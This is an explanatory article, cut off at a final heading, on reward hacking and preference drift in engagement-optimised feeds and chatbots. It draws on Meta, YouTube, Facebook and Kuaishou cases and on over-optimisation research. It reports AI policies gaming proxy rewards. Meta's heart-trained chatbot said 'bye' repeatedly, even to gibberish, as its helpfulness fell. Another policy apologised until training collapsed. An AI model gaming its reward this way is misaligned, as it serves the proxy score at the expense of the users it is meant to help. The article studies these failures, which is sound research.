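# Reward hacking and preference drift on platforms that optimise for engagement

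## How platforms turn user behaviour into a training reward

Social media feeds, video apps and chatbots all have to determine what a user sees next. Feeds have long used software that predicts how the user will react to each candidate video or post and shows the ones with the best expected reaction. Some companies now train chatbots in much the same way. These reactions are forms of engagement, meaning measured use of a product, such as clicks, watch time, replies, conversation length or daily visits. Engagement is appealing as training data largely because users produce enormous quantities of it without being asked anything.

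Engineers train a reward model on past reactions or ratings so that it can score new content. They train the policy, the system that chooses the next video or writes the next reply, to raise that score. The score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for something the company cares about but cannot easily measure. Reward hacking is the usual name for scoring well on the proxy without achieving what the proxy stands for.

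### From a heart reaction to a launch decision

Meta has described nearly all of one such pipeline publicly. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) covers the company's attempt to make its Meta AI chatbot earn more heart reactions, which users leave by pressing and holding on a reply. Hearts are rare, at about one per thousand messages. The team chose them partly because they correlated with users returning. A ten-percentage-point increase in the share of first-day replies that a user hearted was associated with 8% higher odds of that user still being active in the second week. This correlation doesn't establish whether extra hearts would cause anyone to return.

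To build the reward model, the team next took a million logged replies, each with up to ten turns of the preceding conversation and a label recording whether the user had left a heart, and oversampled the replies with hearts until they made up a tenth of the data. It then trained a small version of Llama 3, Meta's language model, on this data to predict the probability that a given reply would get a heart. To check the reward model, the team used it to score ten versions of the chatbot on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts. The scores had a correlation of 0.95 with how many hearts real users had given those versions. However, none of the ten had been trained directly to earn hearts, so this result gives little assurance that the reward model would accurately score a version that had been.

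The team then trained the policy for roughly 10,000 steps. For each prompt, a larger Llama 3 model wrote four replies, reward models scored them, and training pushed the policy towards the top-scoring reply. The helpfulness score had a weight of 0.7 and the safety score a weight of 0.3. The team produced three candidates by giving the heart score a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3.

The candidates then went into an A/B test, a live experiment in which randomly chosen users get a new version and the rest keep the old one. Each candidate answered at least a million prompts. The version with a weight of 0.1 received 9.7% more hearts than the baseline. The version with a weight of 0.3 received 28% more, which raised the share of messages that received a heart from 0.1% to 0.128%.

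After a test like this, the company decides whether to launch. Han and colleagues suggest that the reward model can also be used before any live test to block versions with a lower predicted rate of hearts, as long as separate checks cover qualities such as helpfulness, factuality and safety. A launched version generates new logs, and the cycle starts again. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta repeating this cycle for its AI characters, with seven-day live tests. A video feed can go through the same stages, with clips replacing replies and watch time replacing hearts.

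### The two formulas

Hearts are yes-or-no labels. Chatbot developers more often work from comparisons, in which a person sees two replies to the same prompt and picks one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lay out the standard way of turning such choices into scores, which goes back to a 1952 paper by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

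Here $x$ is the context: the prompt, or for a feed the user's history. The winning reply is $y_w$, the losing one is $y_l$, and $r$ is the reward model's score. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Two replies with equal scores each win half the time, a lead of one point means winning 73% of the time, and a lead of three points means 95%. Engineers fit the reward model by minimising a loss over $n$ recorded comparisons:

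$$L(r) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(r(x_i,y_{w,i}) - r(x_i,y_{l,i})\big)$$

The loss is small when the model gives the winning reply the higher score, and it grows as the losing reply's lead increases. It is 0.05 when the winner leads by three points and 3.05 when the winner trails by three. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding a hundred points to every reply's score changes nothing. The model can therefore rank two replies without containing any information about whether either is good enough.

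With the reward model in place, engineers train the policy by reinforcement learning: the policy produces outputs, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The usual objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\, r(x,y) \;-\; \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

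The policy $\pi$ assigns a probability to every possible reply. The symbol $\rho$ stands for the mix of contexts that users bring, and $\mathbb{E}$ for an average, so the first term is the average score of the policy's replies. The second term is a penalty for moving far from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the policy as it stood before this round of training. The distance between the two policies is measured by $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average, over the new policy's replies, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each reply is than under the old policy. It is zero if nothing has changed. The number $\tau$ sets the weight of the penalty.

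In the exact solution, each reply's new probability is proportional to its old probability times $e^{r(x,y)/\tau}$, so a smaller $\tau$ magnifies differences in score. One extra point makes a reply about 2.7 times more likely relative to other replies when $\tau = 1$, and about 22,000 times more likely when $\tau = 0.1$. A one-point error in the reward model is therefore tolerable at $\tau = 1$ but dominates the policy's output at $\tau = 0.1$. A feed that scores every clip and always shows the top one is the limiting case, with no penalty.

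### Three clips and three failures

Suppose such a feed has three clips to choose from. The reward model predicts how many minutes a particular user will watch each one, and afterwards the user rates the experience on a scale where zero means indifference.

| Clip | Predicted minutes | Actual minutes | User's rating afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 8 | +6 |
| B | 12 | 12 | −2 |
| C | 15 | 5 | 0 |

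The feed shows C because it has the highest prediction, 15. The prediction is wrong, and the user leaves after five minutes. This is a small example of over-optimisation, which in a real system means training so hard against a reward model that the score keeps rising while the outcome it predicts stalls or falls. The company also loses, since either of the other clips would have kept the user longer.

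The engineers fix the model, C's prediction drops to 5, and the feed now shows B. Watch time rises from five minutes to twelve, but the user's rating falls from 0 to −2. The repair worked as intended and left the user worse off than the bug did. Researchers would describe B as a case of the engagement–preference gap, the difference between what raises engagement and what serves a user's considered preferences, meaning what the user endorses on reflection rather than what they do in the moment. Some models of users treat this as a conflict between an impulsive self and a reflective one. Greater accuracy would not fix this failure, because the prediction for B was already right. B gets four more minutes of watch time than A but rates eight points lower, and a system that counts only minutes does not take the ratings into account. The rating is also a proxy, since people may rate a clip by what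 they think they ought to like, but it is at least meant to measure their considered preferences.

The third failure takes longer to appear. Suppose the feed shows the user clips like B for a month, and the user now rates B at +1. The system's selection of clips has changed what the user wants. This is called a preference shift, and over many repetitions it becomes preference drift. It leaves open whether to count the user's earlier rating of −2 or the new rating of +1.

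There is a case for using either rating. People do acquire tastes, and a rule that always used the earlier rating would count every case of learning to enjoy a difficult kind of music as a loss. Using the later rating creates a worse problem, because the platform gets credit for any change that makes its users easier to please, and a policy trained on later ratings would favour content that causes such changes. B's ratings alone are not enough to distinguish an acquired taste from lowered expectations. The user's current rating of A would help. If it is still +6, B remains the worse choice even by the user's new standards. B is the better choice by those standards only if the month has also lowered A's rating below +1, which would be grounds for suspicion. It would also help to know what a month of A would have done. A cautious rule would keep the earlier rating unless the user, told how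 the change came about, endorses it. Such endorsement is hard to measure, and choosing whose standard applies remains difficult despite formal work on changing preferences.

### What a live test can catch

An A/B test on engagement detects only the first of these failures. It does so by measuring engagement instead of predicting it. If half the users get a feed that shows C and the other half keep one that shows A, the test will show an average watch time of five minutes for C and eight for A, whatever the reward model predicted. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) note in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* that simple averages of this kind are unbiased. The model's forecast has no such guarantee. A company that tests twenty versions and launches the best one will still tend to overstate its gain, since some of the winner's margin is luck, but a second test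 of the winner corrects this.

A test of B against A accurately shows a 50% gain in watch time. The company could detect the problem by surveying users in both groups, but not from the watch-time figures, which would still be higher for B.

Preference shift goes undetected partly because tests are short. *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another* (Dean, Dong and colleagues, 2024) argues that standard recommender designs treat users' tastes as fixed quantities to estimate, and it illustrates what this omits with a toy model. A user's attention span halves at each step and then grows by the quality of the video shown. Watch time is quality multiplied by attention span. If quality stays at 1, attention span and watch time both settle at 2. If quality then rises to 2, watch time jumps at once to 4, then climbs through 6 and 7 towards 8 as attention span grows. A test that stopped after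 the first step would report a doubling when the lasting effect is a quadrupling. The same lag can hide harm, since a feed that wears its users down may look fine in the first week. A longer test would capture these delayed effects, but a rise in watch time would still look the same whether the product had improved or the users had changed.

Meta's use of hearts as a training reward produced a hack that passed its live test. In the version that gave hearts the most weight, the share of replies containing "bye" rose to 2.8%, from 0.72% in the baseline. In some conversations, the chatbot said farewell turn after turn to a user who had typed only gibberish. Users often leave a heart as they wrap up a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as the average message to have earned one. But saying goodbye early does not make a conversation go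 well. Hearts still rose 28%, making this version the clear winner on that measure. Han and colleagues found the farewells by reading replies, and also found that the version's helpfulness score had dropped by 16%. The test cannot show how much of the 28% increase came from the farewells and how much from the more cheerful tone that training also produced. The reward model had broadly been right about hearts, but hearts had become a poorer guide to whether the chatbot was useful.

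### Why optimisation finds the errors

In a large catalogue, wrong predictions like the one for clip C would not be bad luck, though one out of three could be. The general principle is Goodhart's law, usually worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who made the point about monetary policy in 1975, but this wording came later.

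Part of the explanation is arithmetic. Each clip's score is its true value plus some error. For a clip picked at random the errors average out. For the clip with the highest score they do not, because having a large error in its favour is one of the ways a clip gets to the top. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives the expected overestimate for the best-scoring of $N$ items as

$$\sqrt{V(1-\lambda)}\; m_N$$

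where $V$ is the variance of the errors, $\lambda$ is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between items, and $m_N$ is the expected maximum of $N$ draws from a standard normal distribution. Suppose predictions of watch time are typically off by three minutes and the clips are in truth equally good, so that $\lambda = 0$. The best-scoring of ten clips will then look about 4.6 minutes better than it is. The best-scoring of a thousand will look 9.7 minutes better. Nothing about the model got worse between the two cases; the search got wider.

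This can happen even with an accurate model. Bastani and colleagues tested the problem on the assignment of refugees to cities where they are likely to find work. They built a simulated population in which no assignment could do better than chance, then optimised assignments against a predictive model and used a model to estimate the benefit. The estimated gain in employment was around 60%, although the true gain was zero by construction. They also show mathematically that such false gains can arise even when the model is accurate on held-out data, and even when one half of the data is used to choose the policy and the other half to evaluate it. Small biases that are harmless on past decisions can become large on the unusual decisions that an optimiser tends to select.

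This second mechanism is the more serious one for trained policies. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes how strong optimisation pushes a policy into regions that the reward model's training data barely covered, where the score depends mostly on superficial correlates of quality. Liu and colleagues make the same point in statistical terms. A reward model is shown to be accurate on one distribution of replies, but optimisation then produces a different distribution, on which nobody has checked it. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) gives an example in which a reward model had learned to score apologies highly, so the policy apologised more and more until training collapsed.

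In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, the first study to measure the effect carefully, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) distinguish the two mechanisms by their consequences. If errors in the score are well-behaved random noise, selecting on the score still improves the outcome, but more slowly than the score predicts. When noise and true quality have equal variance, for instance, half of each predicted gain is real. Such noise alone doesn't make the outcome worse, and they attribute most of the downturn to the reward model failing outside its training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the model will keep rewarding length past the point where it helps.

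Human labels were too expensive for the experiment they had in mind, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton, all then at OpenAI, let a large reward model play the part of the human. This "gold" model labelled pairs of replies, smaller reward models learned from the labels, and policies optimised against the smaller models. The gold score rose at first and then fell. With $d$ for the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the gold score when a system writes $n$ replies and keeps the best-scoring one followed

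$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $\alpha$ captures the initial rate of improvement and $\beta$ how quickly the errors catch up. The curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and by $d = \alpha/\beta$ all the improvement has gone. They settled on the formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000, and it then held up in a fresh experiment at 60,000. Larger reward models had smaller values of $\beta$, so the downturn came later.

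That work left unclear how the safe distance depends on the quantity of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply a formula. With $M$ comparisons in the training data and a divergence limit of $K$, the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

The smaller of the two sets the ceiling. Letting the policy move further than about $\log M$ brings no more real improvement and risks over-optimisation. Because of the logarithm, collecting more data helps only a little. In the experiments, $M$ ran from 600 comparisons to 300,000, a five-hundredfold increase, over which $\sqrt{\log M}$ rises by only about 40%. The measured peaks fitted the predicted curve closely, but a 70-billion-parameter model stood in for the human judge. The paper leaves to future work whether the law holds for actual people.

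In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove for a simplified class of policies that a wrong score usually does little harm if it is below the policy's current average, or if the policy was very unlikely to produce that output. Scoring a mediocre output too low can even speed up learning by keeping the policy from settling on it. The harmful error is a high score for a poor output, as with clip C. The result about unlikely outputs also seems to apply less to feeds than to chatbots, because it relies on a policy that starts from its existing behaviour and changes gradually, whereas a feed that scores its whole catalogue will come across the unlikely clip on the first pass.

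In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove that under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable system pursuing a fixed, imperfect objective over outcomes does worse than one acting at random. Their theorem concerns systems far more capable than any recommender, but it follows the same pattern as the measured curves, including that the same flawed objective yields good results when capability is held to the right level.

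Engineers have several ways to keep the policy where the reward model is reliable. The standard one is a divergence penalty, but Gao and colleagues found that in their setting it worked much like stopping training early and did not raise the best achievable gold score. They calculated that collecting fresh labels as the policy changes should help more, since each new reward model covers the region the policy has moved into. A company with enough traffic can also drop the reward model and train on live reactions directly. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese video app Kuaishou, compares this option with using a reward model.

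All of these bring the policy closer to the recorded reactions. Gao and colleagues note that over-optimisation can also come from a mismatch between the labels and what people want, which their experiment could not capture because it treated the gold model as correct by definition. On a feed, watch time is not guaranteed to match what users want, and more accurate predictions would not correct a mismatch. Clip B held the user for exactly the predicted twelve minutes, so there was no prediction error left to remove.

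## YouTube and Facebook: changing what the feed is optimised for

A company that sees its feed favouring content like clip B can change the measure it optimises for. YouTube and Facebook have both done this, and both said the new measure was closer to what users valued. Company posts, leaked documents and a few experiments show how much each change reduced the old measure and how creators responded.

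### YouTube's move from clicks to watch time

YouTube began building its recommender in 2008. At first it ranked videos by popularity and showed everyone the same "Trending" page. For the next few years its suggestions aimed to produce views, and a view began with a click. In a 2021 post on the system's history, YouTube describes a viewer who wants highlights of a Wimbledon match, clicks on one promising thumbnail after another, and finds fans talking about the match in their bedrooms. Each of those clicks counted as a success because it produced a view, even though the video disappointed the viewer.

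In 2012 YouTube began optimising for watch time instead of views. It announced that it would now favour videos that increased a viewer's total time on the site, including time spent on whatever they watched next. It also pointed out that longer viewing brought more opportunities for revenue. Views fell by 20% and watch time rose, both immediately.

Creators had already started guessing at the new rules. Some shortened their videos so that viewers would be more likely to finish them, and others lengthened theirs to increase watch time. YouTube told both groups that either change might backfire, because the system was optimising for the whole viewing session.

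In the announcement, YouTube also stated the assumption behind the new proxy: "If viewers are watching more YouTube, it signals to us that they're happier." By 2021 the company had dropped that assumption. The later post says that "not all watchtime is equal" and gives the example of staying up late watching random videos instead of learning a language.

### Surveys as a reward

A YouTube spokeswoman told Fortune (2019) that the company had changed its recommender in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction", which it measured through viewer surveys, shares, likes and dislikes. The surveys ask viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and YouTube counts only the time spent on videos rated four or five stars as "valued watchtime".

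Most views produce no survey answer, so YouTube trains a model on the answers it has and uses it to predict how other viewers would have responded. It keeps some answers out of the training data to check the predictions. The model is a reward model like the one Meta trained on hearts, but it learns from star ratings.

Suppose the model gives clip A from the previous section a 90% chance of a high rating and clip B a 30% chance, and the feed multiplies each chance by minutes watched. A is then worth 7.2 valued minutes and B only 3.6, although the viewer watches B for longer. YouTube doesn't publish its formula, but any rule of this kind can reverse the order that watch time alone would give.

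YouTube gives no response rate for its surveys. Meta gives more detail about a similar system for Reels, Facebook's short videos. It collects thousands of answers a day (Meta, 2026), on a service with more than two billion users. Even ten thousand answers a day would be one for every 200,000 users.

To make up for this, Meta shows a single question in randomly chosen viewing sessions, asking users to rate how well the video matches their interests on a scale of one to five. It reweights the answers to correct for differences in who saw the question and who replied, then reduces them to yes or no. Next it trains a small model that takes as inputs the main ranking model's existing predictions, such as how likely the user is to like a video, and some new features. The small model only has to learn how predicted behaviour relates to survey answers, which takes far less data than learning about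 users and videos from scratch. Meta can then estimate a survey answer for any user and any video.

The estimates are better than what they replaced, though far from reliable. When Meta used its earlier rules of thumb to identify videos that matched a user's interests, users agreed only 48.3% of the time. The survey model raised this to 63.2%. In a live test on more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84%, and total engagement rose by 5.2%.

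That last figure is good news but also a reason for caution, because Meta built the survey model largely out of predictions of engagement, so it is best at finding videos that users both enjoy and engage with. When the main model predicts the same behaviour for two videos that users would rate differently, the survey model can only use its extra features to tell them apart. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) similarly argues that most earlier methods still rely on behavioural proxies or strong assumptions about cause and effect.

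YouTube also never fully replaced watch time with surveys. In 2019 it published a reinforcement-learning recommender that chose candidates from a catalogue of around a million videos, and a separate model then ranked those candidates. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the main measure of the recommender's success was the time users spent watching.

YouTube notes that someone may also be very satisfied by a video that misinforms them, such as one claiming that the Earth is flat. For news and similar topics, it therefore lets human evaluators' judgements override the other signals, and uses a further model to extend those judgements to the whole site. In 2019 YouTube began demoting "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules. US watch time on these videos from recommendations, excluding channels that viewers subscribed to, fell by 70%. An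 earlier demotion of tabloid-style content did not reduce total watch time, which rose by 0.5% over two and a half months.

### Facebook's interaction score

Facebook moved away from watch time while YouTube was trying to refine it. In January 2018 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the News Feed would favour "meaningful social interactions" between friends and family over passive viewing, and said he expected time on the site to fall. Facebook (2018) said in its results for the end of 2017 that changes such as showing fewer viral videos had already cut use by roughly 50 million hours a day, which Fortune (2018) put at about 5% of the total.

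Zuckerberg justified the change by citing research suggesting that passive viewing was worse for well-being than talking to people. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, used internal documents to report a second motive. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, people were posting less about their own lives, and staff feared that users might eventually leave.

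The new score gave one point for a like, five for a reaction emoji or a reshare without text, and 30 for a significant comment, message or reshare. Multipliers then adjusted the total according to whether the people were friends, members of the same group or strangers. The team had little time to choose these numbers. CNN quotes a question from an internal note about how to use "rigorous research and science" to weigh a like against a comment "in a little over one month". A Facebook spokeswoman replied that the company had done considerable research on the score and tested several versions, and that it was not a "sea change" because ranking had always taken likes, comments and shares into account.

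Under these weights, forty substantial comments earned a post 1,200 points, more than it would get from a thousand likes. The comments counted the same whether people were congratulating the author or insulting each other.

Tests in August 2018 found that people were spending less time on Facebook, as predicted. The decline in comments had slowed, and the number of people using Facebook each day had mostly improved. Users also found posts from close friends more meaningful. But in repeated surveys by Facebook's data scientists that summer, many users said their feeds had got worse.

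Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, wrote to Facebook that autumn about a BuzzFeed list of things that "almost all white people are guilty of saying". It had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race, while BuzzFeed's articles on self-care and animals did poorly. Staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". Peretti had a commercial interest, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of the year, but Facebook's own researchers heard much the same from political parties. One party in Poland estimated that its posts had gone from an even mix of positive and negative to 80% negative, and explicitly attributed this to the change. Parties in Spain said that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. Researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India.

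These accounts come from the parties themselves, which have reasons to blame an algorithm for their tone. Figures on the tone of debate are inconclusive. Insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose by 43% over 15 months, for instance, but those months followed the clashes over Catalan independence, which could also explain the rise. Facebook's internal data on content are stronger evidence. Its researchers found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares", and the score rewarded reshares heavily.

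Some people gamed the formula more directly. Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, report that until 2020 a comment containing only a full stop counted for as much as 15 likes. This is reward hacking by users and publishers rather than by a learned policy.

### Why clickbait and quality rise together

Peretti's complaint describes an incentive, and Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, work out where such an incentive leads when creators compete. Each creator in their model makes one piece of content and chooses an amount of quality, $q$, and an amount of "gaming", $g$, which covers clickbait, outrage and similar tricks. In their simplest example the three quantities that matter are

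$$\text{engagement} = q + g, \qquad \text{user's benefit} = q - \frac{g}{t} + \alpha, \qquad \text{creator's cost} = q + \gamma g$$

Quality and gaming both raise engagement, but users like quality and dislike gaming. The user's tolerance for gaming is $t$, and the benefit they get from content made with no effort is $\alpha$. The effort that gaming takes relative to quality is $\gamma$, which lies between 0 and 1. The platform excludes items with a negative benefit, which the user would refuse, and shows the remaining item with the highest engagement. The creator of that item earns 1, and each creator's effort is subtracted from their payoff.

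In an example with two creators, $t$ and $\alpha$ both equal 1 and clickbait costs nothing to produce. A creator who adds neither quality nor clickbait offers the user a benefit of 1 and has an engagement score of 0. Adding one unit of clickbait raises the score to 1 but uses up the user's entire benefit. Any more would drive the user away unless the creator also adds quality. With half a unit of quality, the creator can use 1.5 units of clickbait, for a score of 2. With a full unit of quality, the creator can use two units of clickbait, for a score of 3, but the production cost then equals the value of winning.

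Creators therefore use quality to make up for clickbait. Better items also contain more clickbait, and users gain nothing from the improvement because creators add enough clickbait to cancel it out.

Neither creator can settle on a fixed level of effort, because the other could win by doing slightly more. In equilibrium, both vary their effort unpredictably, and the platform shows the higher-scoring item. The averages below, calculated from the paper's formulas, describe what the user sees.

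| How the platform ranks | Quality | Clickbait | Engagement | User's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By engagement, clickbait free | 0.67 | 1.67 | 2.33 | 0 |
| By engagement, clickbait at half the price of quality | 0.14 | 1.06 | 1.19 | 0.08 |
| By quality alone | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 | 1.67 |
| At random | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Immorlica and colleagues prove that, in this model, random ranking is better for users than engagement ranking whenever all users have the same tolerance and effortless content has some value to them ($\alpha > 0$). This is true even though random ranking gives creators no reason to make any effort. If effortless content has no value, users gain nothing under either rule. In a variant of the model with two kinds of users, either rule can be better.

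Making clickbait harder to produce also lowers quality, from 0.67 to 0.14 in the table. Creators still need clickbait to win, and the resources they put into it no longer go into quality. The paper concludes that platforms may do better to publish their ranking formulas, since secrecy makes gaming harder. Facebook has long argued that publishing its weights would help people with bad intentions. The theorem does not settle that dispute, because it covers the quality of what users see and assumes that they can refuse anything harmful.

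For some populations whose users differ in how much clickbait they tolerate, ranking by engagement produces less engagement than ranking by quality would. This is the result most relevant to a company's own interests. When users differ in this way, each creator does best under engagement ranking by aiming at one narrow group. With $N$ sufficiently different groups, a creator can expect to win only about one user in $N$, and so invests only about $1/N$ in quality. As the number of groups grows, quality approaches zero under engagement ranking but stays at 0.67 under quality ranking. An ordinary A/B test would not reveal the loss of engagement, because creators make content for the feed that most people have, and the small group on an experimental feed sees the same posts in a different order.

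The model may understate the harm because it assumes that users can judge an item before opening it and never accept one that leaves them worse off, whereas real clickbait works by misleading people. However, its quality ranking is an ideal that no platform can apply, because quality cannot be observed directly. Immorlica and colleagues suggest sparse user feedback as a rough substitute, and the satisfaction surveys provide such feedback.

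They also looked for the predicted link between quality and gaming in survey data from 1,730 users of Twitter, now X. Angrier tweets got more likes, but the correlation was only 0.13 in the engagement-ranked feed. This is weak support because likes are used as the measure of quality, and anger may attract likes by itself.

### Repairs and what they cost

Facebook's staff proposed many fixes to the interaction score, and how the company responded is the best evidence of what it was willing to lose. The simplest case is the angry reaction, which was worth five likes in 2017 and four in 2018. In 2019 data scientists found that angry reactions were much more common on misinformation and toxic posts, but proposals to lower the weight failed that year. In 2020 Facebook cut the weight of all reactions to one and a half likes, and in September it cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero. Merrill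 and Oremus report that users then saw less misinformation and graphic violence, and that their activity did not change.

The lack of any downside is less surprising given how rarely people used the angry reaction. Users clicked it 429 million times a week, compared with 63 billion likes and 11 billion "love" reactions. Even at five points each, angry reactions supplied less than 2% of the points from those three sources. They mattered mainly for the few posts that attracted many of them.

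Other repairs failed for technical reasons. Facebook usually demoted a harmful post by halving its ranking score. The average post scored a few hundred, but in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few reached a billion, which was high enough to keep a post at the top of the feed even after its score was halved.

A third group of repairs threatened engagement directly. One part of the score, "downstream MSI", boosted posts that people were likely to share or comment on further down a chain of reshares. Removing it for civic and health topics reduced false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. When Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, proposed going further, Zuckerberg was open to a test. But Stepanov wrote in her notes of the meeting: "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." A separate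 internal plan for countries at risk of unrest listed reshare demotions with "proven effects" on misinformation, and proposed to judge them partly on "core growth metrics like MSI and Sessions" (a session is one occasion on which a user opens Facebook).

*Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) describes a test whose outcome was decided by sessions, the number of times users opened Facebook. Facebook asked users whether posts they had seen were "good for the world" or "bad for the world". Posts that reached many people were more likely to be rated "bad for the world". The team trained a model to predict these answers and demoted the posts it predicted users would rate as bad. Users saw less objectionable content, but they also opened Facebook less often. "The results were good except that it led to a decrease in sessions," the team wrote. It then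 tried demoting a larger set of posts less strongly. Facebook launched this second version, which left more of the objectionable posts in the feed and had no effect on sessions or time spent.

The survey question was about a post's effect on the world, and a user may well want to see a post that they consider bad for it. The test therefore measures the gap between engagement and preference imperfectly, but it is a direct record of a company choosing between a survey-trained objective and a measure of use.

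Facebook disputed what such episodes imply. A spokesman told Roose and colleagues that the company never changed the News Feed solely because of the effect on time spent, and that their sources had no decision-making authority. In *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, Nick Clegg (2021), then Facebook's vice president of global affairs, rejected the wider charge that the company ignored inconvenient research. He argued that for some ideas the "tradeoffs against other important considerations are worse than the proposed fix". This is reasonable in general, and leaked memos over-represent the staff who lost an argument. But Clegg does not address the interaction score there or say what the other considerations were. In the test of "bad for the world" posts, the team named sessions as a competing consideration in its own summary.

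### Turning the ranking off

Academic researchers working with Meta tested a more drastic change around the 2020 US election and published the results in 2023. According to the journalist Mathew Ingram, they replaced the usual ranking with a chronological feed, newest posts first, for more than 20,000 Facebook users and a similar number of Instagram users. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, but less uncivil content on Facebook. Their political attitudes and polarisation did not measurably change over three months.

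The fall in time spent is strong evidence that the ranking does what the companies built it to do. The finding on attitudes is harder to interpret. The economist Tom Cunningham (2023) cites data showing that the gap between how warmly Americans feel towards their own party and towards the other grew by about one standard deviation between 1978 and 2020. Even if one cause produced the entire rise, it would have added less than a hundredth of a standard deviation in an average three months, too little for most experiments to detect. Cunningham also notes that other countries show no common trend, which counts against social media as a simple explanation.

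The comparison feed was also unusual for part of the experiment. A few days after the election, Facebook temporarily gave more weight to its scores for the quality of news publishers, and mainstream outlets became more prominent. Some employees called this version the "nicer news feed". Publishers also kept writing for the ranked feed that nearly everyone else had, so the experiment could not show what they would produce if Facebook dropped engagement ranking altogether.

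### The two feeds in 2026

YouTube now describes its goal as long-term user value. Todd Beaupré, a director at the company, told PPC Land that YouTube judges this by whether people return and feel that the platform delivered. Click rates, watch time, likes, comments and surveys all contribute, with no fixed weights. He gives the example of a viewer who keeps watching for a payoff that never comes, which would count as a success if measured by watch time. Search Engine Journal quotes him describing the surveys as a way to learn how viewers feel as well as what they do.

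Facebook has combined its predictions in a similar way since at least 2021, when Facebook's *How Does News Feed Predict What You Want to See?* said that the company used surveys to decide how much each predicted action should count. Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, updated in June 2026, describes how the feed ranks posts from friends, groups and pages that a user follows. A lightweight model picks about 500 posts, larger models predict how the user will respond to each, and the feed shows them in order of a combined score. A longer list from Meta mentions more than 100 prediction models. The group that Meta uses most includes the chance that a user will "meaningfully interact" with a post by commenting, reacting, sharing or spending time on it. The chance that the user will find the post worth their time is in a group that Meta uses less.

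Reels ranking depends more on viewing. Meta's *Facebook Reels AI system*, also from June 2026, lists ten significant predictions. Seven concern whether the user will open a reel, how long they will watch and whether they will carry on to another. The other three are the chances that the user will like the reel, hide it or ask for less of the same. The survey model described in January is not among the ten, although Meta says its score gives a "modest boost" to videos that users are likely to find interesting.

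### Which losses the companies accepted

Both companies have accepted large drops in some measure of engagement. YouTube lost a fifth of its views, and Facebook lost about 5% of the time people spent on it. The measures they valued more, watch time at YouTube and daily users at Facebook, held steady or improved. Facebook's stronger demotion of "bad for the world" posts reduced how often people came back, and the company replaced it with a weaker one.

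There is a reasonable case for protecting that measure. People who regret their time on a service have a reason to stop using it, so return visits should reflect considered preferences better than clicks or minutes do. A Facebook employee made this argument in an internal training video: "People will probably leave the app if it's bad for them." The argument is weaker where people return out of habit, or because their friends are there and rival services are similar. It also does little to address harms to people other than the user, which the "bad for the world" survey asked about.

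Facebook has made exceptions to engagement-based ranking for politics and news. In 2021 it began putting less weight on predicted comments and shares for political posts, and an executive said that the drawbacks of using engagement signals for those posts outweighed the benefits. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (Talaga, Wertz and colleagues, 2025) examined 5.2 million posts from 40 news organisations and found that the company had made news less visible. These changes followed years of public criticism and affected content that Facebook could show less of without redesigning the rest of the feed.

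The company's attitude to time spent has since reversed. In early 2018 its executives reassured investors that the business was strong despite the lost hours. On its earnings call for the third quarter of 2025, Meta (2025) told investors that better recommendations had increased time on Facebook by 5%, and that Reels was generating revenue at a rate of more than $50 billion a year.

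## Kuaishou: a video recommender trained against a learned preference score

Kuaishou is a Chinese short-video company whose main app and lighter version, Kuaishou Lite, have 400 million daily users. In 2025 it published two detailed reports on a recommender called OneRec. The company first trained OneRec to raise a learned score of user preference, then switched to training it on users' actual reactions, partly because it worried about reward hacking.

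### Generating a video instead of ranking a list

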